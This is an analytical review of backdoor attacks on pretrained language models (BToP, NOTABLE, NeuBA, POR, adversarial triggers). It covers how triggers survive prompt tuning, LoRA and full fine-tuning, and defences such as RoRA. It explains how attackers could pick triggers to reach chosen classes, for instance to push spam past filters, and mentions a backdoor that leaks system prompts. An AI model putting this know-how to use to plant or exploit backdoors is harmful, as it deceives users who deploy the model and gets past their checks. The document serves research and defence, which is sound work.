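The attack success rate averages 99.5%. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger averages 83.8% with the clean backbone and 82.9% with the poisoned one. On five tasks the gap is smaller than the variation between templates, and on the sixth, the SST film reviews, the poisoned backbone is more accurate.

Opposite pairs suit the any-trigger count particularly well, but the count does not show how reliably any one trigger produced a given class. Xu and colleagues also plotted the output vectors at the blank after training, with and without one of the triggers, which gives evidence that does not depend on the count. The two sets of points were clearly separate on all six tasks.

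The success rate changed little on hate speech, SST and news topics as the number of training examples varied from 8 to 128 per class.

### Why a few examples hardly move the mapping

Training could change every weight in these experiments, so freezing does not explain why the backdoor survived. Xu and colleagues based BToP on the intuition that prompt-based fine-tuning does not change the language model much. They did not measure how far the weights or the triggered outputs moved, but the set-up makes this plausible.

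The model processed only 320 examples in training, from ten passes over 16 examples in each of two classes, and the learning rate was low. It also started close to a solution, because the backbone could already fill in blanks and its first answers needed only modest corrections. In full fine-tuning, an untrained head makes early errors that cause larger corrections to the backbone.

A backdoor can also work when the triggered output shifts away from the predefined vector, as long as the classifier still assigns both to the same class.

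However, the experiments do not separate the effect of the template from that of the small dataset, because Xu and colleagues did not put a classification head on a poisoned backbone and train it on the same few examples. A head might have made little difference, since most of POR's triggers began to weaken under full fine-tuning only at around 128,000 reviews, 250 times the 512 news stories in the largest BToP training set.

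*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* also reports where the mapping lies in the network. The researchers combined the word vectors of a clean BERT model with the layers of a poisoned one, and vice versa, then compared the outputs with those of the fully poisoned model. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. On triggered text, the poisoned layers with clean word vectors scored 1.00, and the clean layers with poisoned word vectors scored −0.02. The backdoor was therefore in the layers that process every input, where clean training can alter it, rather than in the trigger word's stored vector.

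Clean training most weakened the response to words that mattered for the task. The researchers used ordinary English words as triggers and fine-tuned the poisoned models on positive and negative product reviews. Afterwards, "bad" needed 14.8 copies to take effect and "great" needed 8.4. In a separate model, "the" needed only 1.7, although it appeared more than 40,000 times in the training data. The researchers suggest that sentiment training hardly changes how the model treats words that carry no sentiment.

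The result for "the" complicates the argument that a trigger survives because it never occurs in the user's data. However, the researchers found that the poisoned model produced the predefined vector only when a text contained enough occurrences of the word, and ordinary reviews might seldom contain that many.

### Triggers that nobody planted

An attacker trains a planted trigger to have an overwhelming effect, so its survival is a rather blunt test of how much a classifier inherits. Xu and colleagues' adversarial triggers, which they call AToP (adversarial triggers on prompt-based learning), exploit weaknesses that arose by accident. To find them in a clean RoBERTa-large, the researchers looked for a string t that makes the correct word for a blank as improbable as possible, by minimising the average of

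log p(y | x ⊕ t)

where y is the correct word for the blank in passage x. The search used no data from any classification task. Many of the strings it turned up resemble debris from web pages, such as button labels and scraps of code, which the researchers attribute to poorly cleaned pretraining data.

They inserted these strings into the inputs of prompt-based classifiers for the same six tasks. For comparison, they ran a similar search for fully fine-tuned classifiers, looking for strings that move the output at the special token as far as possible. The table shows average success rates over the six tasks for five-token strings, with random words as a baseline.

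| Inserted text | Prompt-based fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 17.7% | 7.0% |
| Strings found by searching the clean backbone | 49.9% | 9.3% |

The strings did 32 percentage points better than random words in the prompt-based classifiers. In the fully fine-tuned classifiers, they did barely better than random words, and three-token strings did slightly worse.

A prompt-based classifier trained on a few examples evidently stays close enough to its backbone to keep accidental flaws as well as planted ones. A string that makes the backbone mispredict a missing word in an encyclopedia article can also cause errors in the classifier's hate speech detection, even though every weight was free to change during training. These strings succeeded less often as the number of training examples rose, but the planted triggers did not, so even modest amounts of data can reduce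 the weaker flaws a classifier inherits from its backbone.

The template also has a large effect on the success rate. Across the two sets of five-token strings tested, the rate averaged 33% for templates with wording and 65% for those with only a blank. On news topics, the rates were 8% and 61%. Wording may indicate more clearly what belongs in the blank, which would make it harder for a stray string to change the model's prediction.

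The flaws appear in more than one backbone. When the researchers tried strings found on RoBERTa-large on prompt-based classifiers built from BERT-large, the strings succeeded on an average of 41% of inputs.

The resistance of fully fine-tuned models is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues attribute it to training, because their plots show that full fine-tuning drastically shifts the output at the special token. But the plots also show that the strings hardly moved that output to begin with, so the search may have failed to find a good trigger. At the blank, the search could optimize for a wrong word, but the special token has no correct word, and a large displacement in an arbitrary direction need not change the class.

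Zhang and colleagues seem to take the opposite view of full fine-tuning, since they explain NeuBA's persistence by saying that fine-tuning "has little effect on model parameters". The two accounts are compatible, because small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in the output after 24 layers. But they have different implications for a triggered input, whose output may move much less than a clean input's. POR's triggers at the special token survived full fine-tuning on thousands of reviews, so a classifier that resists accidental triggers may still respond to planted ones.

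## How label words decide what the trigger does

BToP makes the backbone produce a fixed vector at the blank when the trigger is present, but that vector does not correspond to a class until the user chooses label words. The same trigger can therefore make the model classify a review as positive under one verbalizer and negative under another. The calculation that links the vector to a class is short, and an attacker can do most of it before anyone downloads the model.

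### From the blank to a class

A masked language model holds an output vector w for every word in its vocabulary. To score a word, it takes the product of w and the representation h at the blank, then adds a bias b for that word. Leaving out the biases, *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* gives the probability of a class *y* as

p(y | x) = exp(w_y · h) / Σ_y′ exp(w_y′ · h)

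where w_y is the output vector of the label word for *y* and the sum runs over the classes. This matches the earlier verbalizer formula, because the total over the rest of the vocabulary cancels out.

With two label words, only the difference between their scores matters:

s(h) = (w_great − w_terrible) · h + (b_great − b_terrible)

If s is positive, the model classifies the review as positive. A linear classification head computes a score of the same form, so a predefined vector v and its opposite −v again produce different classes unless the biases outweigh the vector's contribution. But a head's weights come from the user's training, while the label words' vectors come from the model that the attacker uploaded.

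This example uses invented values and shortens BToP's vectors from 1,024 numbers to four. The difference w_great − w_terrible is (0.8, −0.3, 0.6, −0.4), and the biases differ by 0.2.

| Predefined vector v | s(v) | s(−v) | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2.3 | −1.9 | Positive and negative |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0.5 | −0.1 | Positive and negative |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0.3 | 0.1 | Both positive |

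The first pair of triggers controls the classifier firmly, with one producing "positive" at 91% probability and the other "negative" at 87%. The second pair also produces different labels, but a slight change in the output could make them the same. The bias outweighs the effect of the third pair, so both of its triggers produce "positive". An attacker with all six triggers would still have a reliable one for each class.

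Now suppose the user chooses "good" and "bad" as the label words instead. Their output vectors differ by (0.5, −0.6, 0.3, 0.5), and their biases are equal. The vector (1, 1, −1, −1) now scores −0.9, so a trigger that made the model classify reviews as positive now makes it classify them as negative, although the backbone has not changed. Swapping the two label words, so that "terrible" stands for positive, reverses the class that every trigger produces.

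With more than two classes, the model predicts the class whose label word scores highest. Ignoring biases, replacing v with −v reverses the ranking, so the opposite trigger selects the word that previously scored lowest. Wei and colleagues used "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great" for reviews of one to five stars. If v gives "great" the highest score and "terrible" the lowest, the original trigger produces five stars, its opposite produces one, and neither produces three.

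If the backbone stays frozen, the attacker knows v and the output vectors and could work out in advance which word each trigger favours. The attacker would still have to guess the label words, but users tend to pick obvious ones. Wei and colleagues used "Yes" and "No" for four of their six classification tasks. A trigger that favoured "Yes" would make the model mark one sentence as following from another, answer a factual question with "true", and label an email as spam. A spammer would therefore want a trigger that favoured "No". These predictions follow from the algebra, but Xu and colleagues do not report which class each BToP trigger produced, so their results cannot confirm them.

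### Where real output layers differ

The derivation assumes that scores are linear in the predefined vector. In BERT and RoBERTa, the last layer's output first passes through another small layer that applies a linear map, an activation function called GELU and a normalisation step. GELU turns 1 into 0.84 but −1 into −0.16, so if the attacker fixes the vector before this layer, v and −v are not exact opposites by the time the model compares them with the label words. They may still fall on different classes, but the derivation does not guarantee it.

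The triggered output also differs from the predefined vector by some error e, which adds (w_great − w_terrible) · e to the difference in scores. This matters mainly for weak pairs like the second one in the table. The error seems to be modest when the backbone is frozen. In most of the cases Wei and colleagues examined, over 90% of the numbers in a triggered output still had the same sign as those in the predefined vector. Prompt-based fine-tuning updates all the weights, so it can change both the output and the label words' vectors.

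Even so, BToP's near-total success on two-class tasks suggests that at least one of its three pairs usually splits.

### When a new head replaces the label words

In prefix tuning, the new head starts from random weights and learns only to separate the user's clean examples. Wei and colleagues found that inserting a trigger moved a sentence's output far from the outputs produced by 200 other inserted words. Clean examples are therefore little help in predicting which side of the head's boundary a predefined vector will fall on.

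Suppose the outputs for clean positive reviews lie near (2, 0) and those for negative reviews near (−2, 0). A head with weights (1, 0.3) and another with weights (1, −0.3) classify them equally well. But if a trigger produces the predefined vector (1, 10), the first head scores it 4 and the second scores it −2, so the trigger's class depends on a weight that the clean data barely constrains. Each head assigns the opposite vector to the opposite class. An attacker with a trigger for each vector can therefore expect to reach both classes, but can't tell which trigger will produce which class.

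*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* tested this by fine-tuning a BERT model poisoned with NeuBA under five random seeds. The class that each trigger produced changed with the seed, but in each run most triggers still sent nearly all inputs to one class. The researchers identified that class by giving the fine-tuned classifier an input that contained only the trigger. On film reviews, even the best of the six triggers varied in reliability, with a success rate for the negative class that averaged 93% and had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across seeds.

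These classifiers were fully fine-tuned, so some of the variation may come from changes in the backbone. Prefix tuning removes that source of variation because it freezes the backbone, but it still uses a randomly initialized head.

### Binding triggers to words instead of vectors

An attacker who expects label words can aim at the words directly. Mei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *NOTABLE*, present an attack that ties a trigger to a group of likely label words, which they call *anchors*. In simplified form, it minimises

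Σ L(z | x; θ) + Σ L(z′ | x ⊕ t; θ)

Here L is the loss for predicting a word at the blank, z is the ordinary answer for clean text x, and z′ is an anchor the attacker wants the model to predict when trigger t is present. BToP pulls the output towards a single point, whereas many different outputs can satisfy NOTABLE's objective, as long as they make the anchors probable.

This gives the trigger a meaning before the user has chosen a task. If the trigger favours positive words, it should favour "great" over "terrible" even if neither is an anchor, provided that words with similar meanings have similar output vectors. The attack can still fail if the user's label words are unrelated in meaning to the anchors. Using unrelated label words may reduce accuracy only slightly. In experiments by Gao, Fisch and Chen, "cat/dog" reached 91.5% on film reviews, compared with 92.7% for "great/terrible".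 Mei and colleagues did not test unrelated label words.

They drew up two lists of anchors. The manual list has five positive words (yes, true, good, real and harmless) and five negative ones (no, false, bad, fake and hate). It happens to include all the label words that Xu and colleagues used for two-class tasks.

The second list came from an automatic search and has about 25 words for each meaning. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a text's class from the representation at the blank. They then applied the classifier to the vocabulary's output vectors and kept the highest-scoring words. The search finds words whose vectors point in the direction that separates the classes, even if a person would not choose them as labels. The positive list includes "admiration" and "applause", but also "clarinet" and "parachute".

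Mei and colleagues tested the attack on BERT-base using six tasks, with thousands of clean training examples for all but the smallest task. One trigger produced the target class on 91.3% to 100% of inputs, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. Untampered backbones gave the target class on 9% to 47% of inputs. The 47% was on RTE, which makes the attack's 100% on that task less striking.

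They also varied the word list used for poisoning but kept the user's label words the same. The table gives success rates on two sets of film reviews and on tweets labelled toxic or non-toxic.

| Anchors used in poisoning | SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual list only | 99.0% | 98.5% | 70.1% |
| Searched list only | 100.0% | 67.8% | 95.5% |
| Both lists | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

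The combined list does best because each list makes up for the other's weakness. Mei and colleagues suggest that the manual list did poorly on Twitter because tweets contain many nonsense words, which may keep the list's anchors from matching the user's label words. Another possibility is that some searched words, such as "abusive" and "disgusting", are closer to the subject of toxicity.

Neither explanation accounts for the film reviews. SST-2 and IMDB both concern positive and negative opinions, yet the searched list scored 100% on SST-2 and 67.8% on IMDB. IMDB reviews are much longer, so a single trigger has more text to outweigh, and a weaker association may fail first. Consistent with this, when the researchers poisoned only 1% of the training samples instead of their usual 10%, success was 98.6% on SST-2 but 83.2% on IMDB and 81.1% on Twitter. Word choice evidently matters, but its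 effect also depends on how much other evidence the trigger must overcome.

The attacker can also choose the direction. On both film-review tasks, triggers tied to positive anchors, negative anchors or both succeeded at least 99.6% of the time.

NOTABLE worked even without label words. When Mei and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned models without a prompt, each of the eight triggers they tried succeeded on at least 98.5% of inputs in three tasks. So a backdoor trained at the blank can affect the output that a new head uses. NOTABLE's triggers may alter the whole representation of the input because, unlike POR, it does not train the outputs at other positions to stay normal in triggered text. The researchers did not test this explanation.

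### Where the association is stored

Mei and colleagues also froze parts of BERT during poisoning to find out which parts the backdoor depends on. The *embedding layer* turns input tokens into vectors, and the *encoder* is the stack of attention layers that processes those vectors.

| Part frozen during poisoning | SST-2 | IMDB | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Embedding layer | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
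| Encoder | 35.0% | 13.7% | 14.6% |

Freezing the encoder removed most of the effect. Untampered BERT models scored 11.2%, 18.5% and 9.2% on the same three tasks, so on IMDB the attack with a frozen encoder did no better than no attack. A noticeable part of the backdoor remained only on SST-2.

Mei and colleagues take this as a reason why NOTABLE outperforms BToP, which they say injects its backdoor into the embeddings. But the experiment froze layers only for NOTABLE, and their description of BToP seems to confuse two meanings of "embedding". BToP fixes the output vector at the blank, which some papers call an embedding, but it does not confine the backdoor to the input word vectors.

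POR also targets an output vector, and the earlier swap of word vectors and layers showed that its backdoor is in the layers too. The better-supported difference between NOTABLE and BToP is that NOTABLE trains the encoder to make a set of words probable, while BToP trains it to produce a fixed vector.

### Does BToP need a manual prompt?

Mei and colleagues claim that BToP works only if the user adopts a manual prompt the attacker specified. They compared the two attacks using manual prompts and *automatic prompts*, which an algorithm selects from ordinary words.

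| Attack and prompt | SST-2 | BoolQ | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToP, manual | 98.5% | 80.1% | 93.5% |
| BToP, automatic | 86.7% | 15.3% | 76.9% |
| NOTABLE, manual | 100.0% | 91.3% | 100.0% |
| NOTABLE, automatic | 100.0% | 92.3% | 99.8% |

The fall from 80.1% to 15.3% on BoolQ is the strongest evidence for their claim. An untampered BERT model scored 9.3% on this task, so by this measure BToP had almost no remaining effect.

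Other results contradict the strong form of the claim. Xu and colleagues poisoned their model without reference to the user's templates, yet the attack worked with every template they tried. Wei and colleagues found that, under P-tuning, BToP succeeded on at least 99.8% of BoolQ inputs with all four backbones. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

| | Xu and colleagues | Mei and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
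|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Manual | Manual or automatic | Soft, starting from manual wording |
| Weights the user trains | All | Not stated | Only the soft prompt |
| Training examples | 16 or 64 per class | 10,000 for BoolQ | 9,427 for BoolQ |
| Backbone | RoBERTa-large | BERT-base, uncased | BERT and RoBERTa, base and large |
| What counts as success | Any of six triggers causes an error | The input gets the target class | Any of six triggers causes an error |

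The backbone is an unlikely explanation. Wei and colleagues tested a BERT-base model, and BToP succeeded on 99.87% of BoolQ inputs with it, although their version distinguished capital letters.

Which weights were trained could matter more. Mei and colleagues call the user's stage fine-tuning and say that users retrain the model, which suggests that the whole backbone changed. If so, training on 10,000 examples might have weakened BToP's backdoor. Wei and colleagues used nearly as many examples but kept the backbone frozen. Such forgetting may help explain why BToP reached only 80.1% even with a manual prompt. It can't by itself explain the further fall with automatic prompts, unless they cause more forgetting than manual ones on the same data.

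The counting method could have an even larger effect. Suppose a BToP trigger reliably makes the model answer "no", but the attacker's target is "yes". A target-class count would record almost no successes, while an any-trigger count could still reach 100%.

Automatic prompts could cause this kind of reversal. The search method of Gao, Fisch and Chen, which Mei and colleagues cite as an example of automatic prompting, can replace label words as well as templates. Mei and colleagues do not say which method they used or whether the label words changed. New label words would change w₁ − w₂, the difference between the two output vectors, and could put a predefined vector on the other side of the boundary, as in the "good/bad" example. NOTABLE would be less affected because its triggers follow the meaning of the words. This explanation fits the BoolQ result better than it fits the other two results,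 where the trigger succeeded on 86.7% and 76.9% of inputs. A single trigger that changed sides should succeed very rarely, unless those figures average several runs with different outcomes.

The P-tuning result shows that BToP can change the answers of a P-tuned classifier, but not that the attacker can obtain either answer equally reliably. The poisoned classifiers that Wei and colleagues trained scored only 62% to 65% on clean BoolQ questions, about what a model would score by always answering "yes". If a model always answers "yes", one trigger that produces "no" and another that leaves "yes" in place are enough for an any-trigger rate of 100%.

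The comparison shows that BToP can become unreliable for an attacker who wants a particular class and does not know how the user will choose the prompt, but it does not show that BToP needs a manual prompt. A test could keep the template fixed, change the label words, and report how often each trigger produces each class. This would distinguish a backdoor that no longer works from one whose trigger now produces a different class.

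### Soft and multi-word verbalizers

All three of these studies gave each class fixed label words. A *soft verbalizer* instead replaces the label word's output vector with a trainable vector for each class. Training then determines which class a predefined vector falls into, much as it does with a new head. If the trainable vectors start from those of real words and move only a little, the attacker's prediction may still hold. Mei and colleagues excluded soft verbalizers from their study, reasoning that these are mainly used for generating text, so NOTABLE has not been tested with them.

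A verbalizer can also assign several words to each class. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* found no significant gain in accuracy from this, so users of few-shot classifiers have little reason to do it. The effect on a backdoor depends on how the verbalizer combines the words' scores. If it averages them, the result is still linear, and the opposite-vector argument holds with the average of each class's output vectors in place of a single vector.

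If the classifier adds the probabilities of each class's label words, two opposite predefined vectors can produce the same label. Suppose one vector gives two positive words scores of 3 and −3 and gives the only negative word a score of 1. The positive words have a combined weight of e³ + e⁻³, or about 20.1, against 2.7 for the negative word. The opposite vector reverses all three scores, which leaves the positive total at 20.1 and lowers the negative weight to 0.4, so both triggers produce "positive". Averaging the scores would have given "negative" for the first trigger and "positive" for the second. Words that mean nearly the same thing should rarely get such different scores, so a list of close synonyms would probably behave much like a single label word.

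## How much of the backdoor survives under each tuning method

Label words or a new head determine which class a trigger produces, but only if the trigger still works after the user's training. Wei and colleagues made the largest set of measurements on frozen backbones. They poisoned base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa and adapted them to six classification tasks. They tested BToP, which acts at the blank, with P-tuning, and NeuBA and POR, which act at the special token, with P-tuning v2.

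### Success rates on frozen backbones

This gave 72 combinations of attack, backbone and task. The attack succeeded on more than 99% of inputs in 39 of them, made up of 20 of the 24 combinations with P-tuning and 19 of the 48 with P-tuning v2. An attack on an input counts as a success if any of six triggers causes an error. The table gives the average over the four backbones, with the lowest of the four in brackets.

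| Task | BToP, P-tuning | NeuBA, P-tuning v2 | POR, P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 100% (100%) | 77.3% (11.1%) | 99.6% (99.0%) |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 99.9% (99.9%) | 60.7% (19.7%) | 98.2% (92.9%) |
| AG News (four topics) | 99.9% (99.7%) | 99.9% (99.9%) | 93.0% (74.0%) |
| Yelp (one to five stars) | 99.4% (99.3%) | 69.4% (16.6%) | 68.4% (18.8%) |
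| Enron (email spam) | 86.4% (76.3%) | 34.0% (13.1%) | 73.2% (26.6%) |
| SMS (text message spam) | 99.9% (99.9%) | 90.4% (67.1%) | 58.1% (21.6%) |

All four P-tuning results below 99% are on Enron. The length of the emails may be the reason, since the researchers inserted a trigger only once per input, and POR's developers needed five or six copies to change the class of a spam email.

The lowest figure in the table is 11%, for NeuBA on RTE with BERT-large. Wei and colleagues call this a complete failure of the attack, and the figure is within the range that random words can produce on a clean backbone. Yet NeuBA scored almost 100% with BERT-large on news topics and text messages. If the researchers used the same poisoned copy throughout, the backdoor was present in the weights, and the prefix trained on RTE happened to suppress it. Theory allows for such accidental suppression but gives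 users no basis for relying on it.

### Reading the partial rates

Some of the middling rates may come from backdoors that were fully intact. If every trigger still produces its predefined vector but all six vectors fall in the same class, the classifier gives that class to every triggered input. It is then wrong about half the time on two balanced classes, 75% of the time on four and 80% on five. Consistent with this, POR scored 74.0% on the four news topics with BERT-large, and NeuBA scored 81.0% and 82.6% on the five Yelp ratings with the two BERT models.

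By the same reasoning, a rate far below 50% on two balanced classes means the triggered outputs no longer reach a single class, so the 11.1% on RTE and the 13.1% on Enron are real losses.

Unbalanced classes can hide a success. On text messages, POR with BERT-large changed the class of only 21.6% of inputs, but the average of the separate rates for spam and legitimate messages was 52.4%. Only about 13% of the messages are spam. If h is the rate for legitimate messages and s the rate for spam, then

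0.87h + 0.13s = 21.6

(h + s) / 2 = 52.4

which gives an h of about 11% and an s of about 94%. The triggers therefore got nearly all of the spam past the filter, which is what a spammer would want, even though this is one of the lowest rates in the study.

### What the user would notice

The poisoned backbones lost little accuracy on clean inputs. The average loss was 1.5 percentage points for BToP under P-tuning, 1.0 for NeuBA under P-tuning v2 and 0.6 for POR under P-tuning v2, and in most of the 72 combinations it was less than one point. The worst case was RoBERTa-large on Yelp under P-tuning, where accuracy fell from 60.8% to 49.9%. A user might investigate a gap that large, but would see it only after training the same prompt on a clean copy of the model.

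Wei and colleagues suggest that P-tuning loses more accuracy because it trains fewer parameters and so relies more on the backbone. They also conclude from the success rates that P-tuning is the more vulnerable method. Both comparisons are flawed because the attack changes along with the tuning method. The choice of attack matters a good deal even under P-tuning v2 alone, where POR averaged 81.8% and NeuBA 72.0%. The difference between 20 out of 24 and 19 out of 48 could therefore come from the attacks, the part of the output they target, the new head or the prefix.

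Wei and colleagues varied the amount of training data but used POR throughout, which avoids this problem. The backdoor faded under full fine-tuning but not with a frozen backbone. They call the frozen-backbone method "prompt-tuning", but it was probably P-tuning v2, since POR acts at the special token.

With 6,000 training examples, the frozen model's outputs for triggered inputs lay close to the predefined vector in a t-SNE plot, while the fine-tuned model's lay far from it. But t-SNE, which reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions, does not preserve distances reliably, so the success rates are the stronger evidence.

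### The same poisoned weights under five methods

Zhao, Gan and colleagues compared tuning methods more directly in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They poisoned a model and then adapted the same weights with full fine-tuning, LoRA, prompt tuning, P-tuning and P-tuning v2. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights and adds a small trained correction to some of the weight matrices.

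Unlike the attacker in the task-agnostic studies, the attacker here knows the user's task. The attacker ties a single trigger to one class and poisons the model with a similar dataset, such as IMDB film reviews when the user will train on SST-2 film reviews. The success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, so several weak triggers cannot combine to produce a high rate. Before adaptation, every attack succeeded at least 95% of the time.

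The table gives success rates on SST-2 for three kinds of trigger: a rare string of letters, a fixed sentence, and a particular sentence structure. The researchers did not run P-tuning v2 on LLaMA, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Backbone and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning | P-tuning | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, rare word | 77.6% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
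| BERT-large, sentence | 68.2% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 95.9% |
| BERT-large, structure | 67.9% | 79.3% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 80.8% |
| RoBERTa-large, rare word | 13.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% | 43.8% |
| RoBERTa-large, sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa-large, structure | 58.5% | 71.1% | 80.6% | 72.7% | 66.4% |
| LLaMA, rare word | 33.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
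| LLaMA, structure | 47.2% | 70.9% | 95.1% | 87.0% | – |

Full fine-tuning has the lowest attack success rate in every row, while prompt tuning and P-tuning barely reduce the rate for rare-word and sentence triggers. For example, with LLaMA and a sentence trigger, full fine-tuning cut the success rate to 14.2%, while the three other methods left it at 100%.

Structure triggers survive less well when the user trains few parameters. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the structure may also occur in the user's clean training data, where the correct labels would weaken the backdoor.

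The researchers also found that the learning rate affected survival more than the other settings they varied. Because they used different learning rates for different methods, some of the differences in the table may be due to the learning rate, though it alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 86 points.

### Full fine-tuning is not a reliable cure

Full fine-tuning removes less of the backdoor on other data than the SST-2 results suggest. When Zhao and colleagues poisoned LLaMA with film reviews and fully fine-tuned it on product reviews, the rare-word trigger still worked 99.6% of the time, and the other two triggers worked more than 90% of the time. On SST-2, Vicuna, another model with 7 billion parameters, kept 98.6% of a rare-word backdoor, while MPT, a third model of that size, kept only 32.8%.

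The rates are also close to 100% for rare-word and sentence triggers on CoLA, a test of whether a sentence is grammatical, but these results are harder to interpret. The attacker's target was class 0, which in CoLA normally means "unacceptable". Adding a stray string or an unrelated sentence can make the text unacceptable, so a classifier with no backdoor might also choose class 0. The paper does not report how often clean backbones chose the target class.

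Two studies from 2026 also found that a backdoor can still work after ordinary retraining. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports an average attack success rate of 99% across 17 backdoored models after one pass of fine-tuning on clean data. One pass is short, but the paper describes fine-tuning on one's own data as practitioners' standard response.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions it runs under, when the input reaches a certain length. The researchers planted it using programming data, and it still worked about 40% of the time after they fine-tuned the model to classify news. The model's accuracy on news was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so the user's ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

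### When prefixes weaken a backdoor

With RoBERTa on SST-2, the average success rate over the three triggers is 90.4% under P-tuning and 58.8% under P-tuning v2. Both methods use the same poisoned weights, triggers and target class, so this is better evidence that a prefix can transmit less of a backdoor than a soft prompt than the comparison by Wei and colleagues.

However, the effect does not appear in every setting. Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who has the user's own training dataset instead of a similar one. Averaging their results for each combination of backbone and task shows how much the attacker's data matters.

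| Backbone and task | P-tuning, similar data | P-tuning v2, similar data | P-tuning, user's data | P-tuning v2, user's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 90.4% | 58.8% | 96.8% | 90.7% |
| BERT, SST-2 | 95.5% | 91.7% | 95.0% | 97.1% |
| RoBERTa, product reviews | 90.7% | 80.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| BERT, product reviews | 81.7% | 66.2% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| RoBERTa, CoLA | 89.6% | 81.3% | 100% | 100% |
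| BERT, CoLA | 81.5% | 82.6% | 98.6% | 99.4% |

Less of the backdoor survived under P-tuning v2 in five of the six cases where the attacker used similar data. The gap nearly disappeared when the attacker had the user's data, and for BERT it reversed slightly.

The researchers attribute the lower rates under P-tuning v2 to its larger number of trainable parameters, which they say makes it more prone to forgetting. Their LoRA results count against this. On RoBERTa-large, a prefix of five vectors adds 5 × 2 × 1,024 = 10,240 parameters to each layer, leaving aside any auxiliary network used in training. LoRA at the rank they used adds 16,384 for each square matrix it adapts, so it trains more parameters per layer even if it adapts only one matrix. Yet on SST-2, LoRA kept an average of 86.0% of the RoBERTa backdoors, compared with 58.8% for the prefix.

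A more likely reason is where the trained vectors act. A prefix has them in every layer, so it can directly disturb the response to a trigger throughout the model, while a soft prompt has them only at the input. Most of this disturbance is accidental, which would explain why the effect varies so much between tasks and backbones.

This would also explain why the attacker's data matters. A model poisoned with the user's own dataset can already do the user's task, so the prefix has less to learn and disturbs the network less than it would after poisoning with merely similar data. Zhao and colleagues likewise suggest that training overwrites less of a backdoor when the data has not shifted, but no one seems to have measured how far the prefixes moved the triggered outputs.

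### LoRA and the strength of an update

LoRA is an intermediate case, since the user trains few parameters but does change the weights the model uses. It replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + sΔW

where ΔW is the product of two narrow matrices and s is a fixed scaling factor. The width of the narrow matrices is the *rank*. At rank 8, the update can respond to at most eight independent directions in its input.

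Several papers blame LoRA's poor record against backdoors on its low rank. Luong and Chen argue in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* that the more important problems are that the update is too weak and points in unhelpful directions. They analyse a single layer that converts a vector straight into class scores. In their model, the correct class beats the attacker's class on a triggered input once s exceeds

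s\* = ρ_bd σ_W / ((ρ_cl − ρ_tr) σ_Δ)

Here σ_W and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the original weight matrix and the update, or the most that each can stretch a vector. The ρ terms describe direction. ρ_bd is how strongly the original weights favour the attacker's class when the trigger is present, ρ_cl is how strongly the update favours the correct class on clean input, and ρ_tr is the most that adding the trigger can change the update's effect. The result applies only if ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr.

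If σ_W is 10, σ_Δ is 0.5, ρ_bd is 0.6, ρ_cl is 0.5 and ρ_tr is 0.2, the threshold is (0.6 × 10) / (0.3 × 0.5), or 40. These values are invented, but Luong and Chen found that LoRA's updates were far weaker than the original weights in BERT and RoBERTa, and their usual scaling factor for those models was only 2. Making the update ten times stronger would lower the threshold to 4. Also improving its direction, so that ρ_cl is 0.8 and ρ_tr is 0.05, would lower the threshold to 1.6, and the usual scaling factor of 2 would be enough.

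The published proof mistakenly uses ρ_bd as an upper limit on the backdoor's strength. The paper's assumption makes it a lower limit, so a stronger backdoor could survive above the stated threshold. Setting ρ_bd to 1, its largest possible value, restores the guarantee but raises the threshold, from 40 to about 67 in the example.

An experiment on LLaMA fits the general pattern. As Luong and Chen increased the update's scaling factor s after training, the attack's success rate stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply. But at very large values, such as 128, accuracy on clean inputs also fell, because scaling up the update amplifies its errors.

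### A LoRA update that suppresses the trigger

Luong and Chen's modified method, RoRA (regularised low-rank adaptation), is meant to change all three terms that an update controls. During training, it randomly switches off some of the original weights so that more of the task is learned in the update, which should raise ρ_cl. It also penalises updates that share directions with the original weights, to lower ρ_tr. After training, it scales up the update in the top three layers until the update's largest singular value matches that of the original matrix.

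With BERT and a rare-word trigger on SST-2, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time under ordinary LoRA and 7.5% under RoRA, with no loss of clean accuracy. Across BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA, RoRA reduced the success rate of rare-word and sentence triggers to between 1.5% and 17.1% on film and product reviews. It did much worse with sentence triggers on CoLA, where the rate was 60.1% for BERT and 74.9% for RoBERTa. Some of those successes may not be due to the backdoor, since inserting an unrelated sentence can make the text unacceptable. The rare-word trigger succeeded only about 5% of the time in the same two models, so inserting a stray word evidently does not have the same effect.

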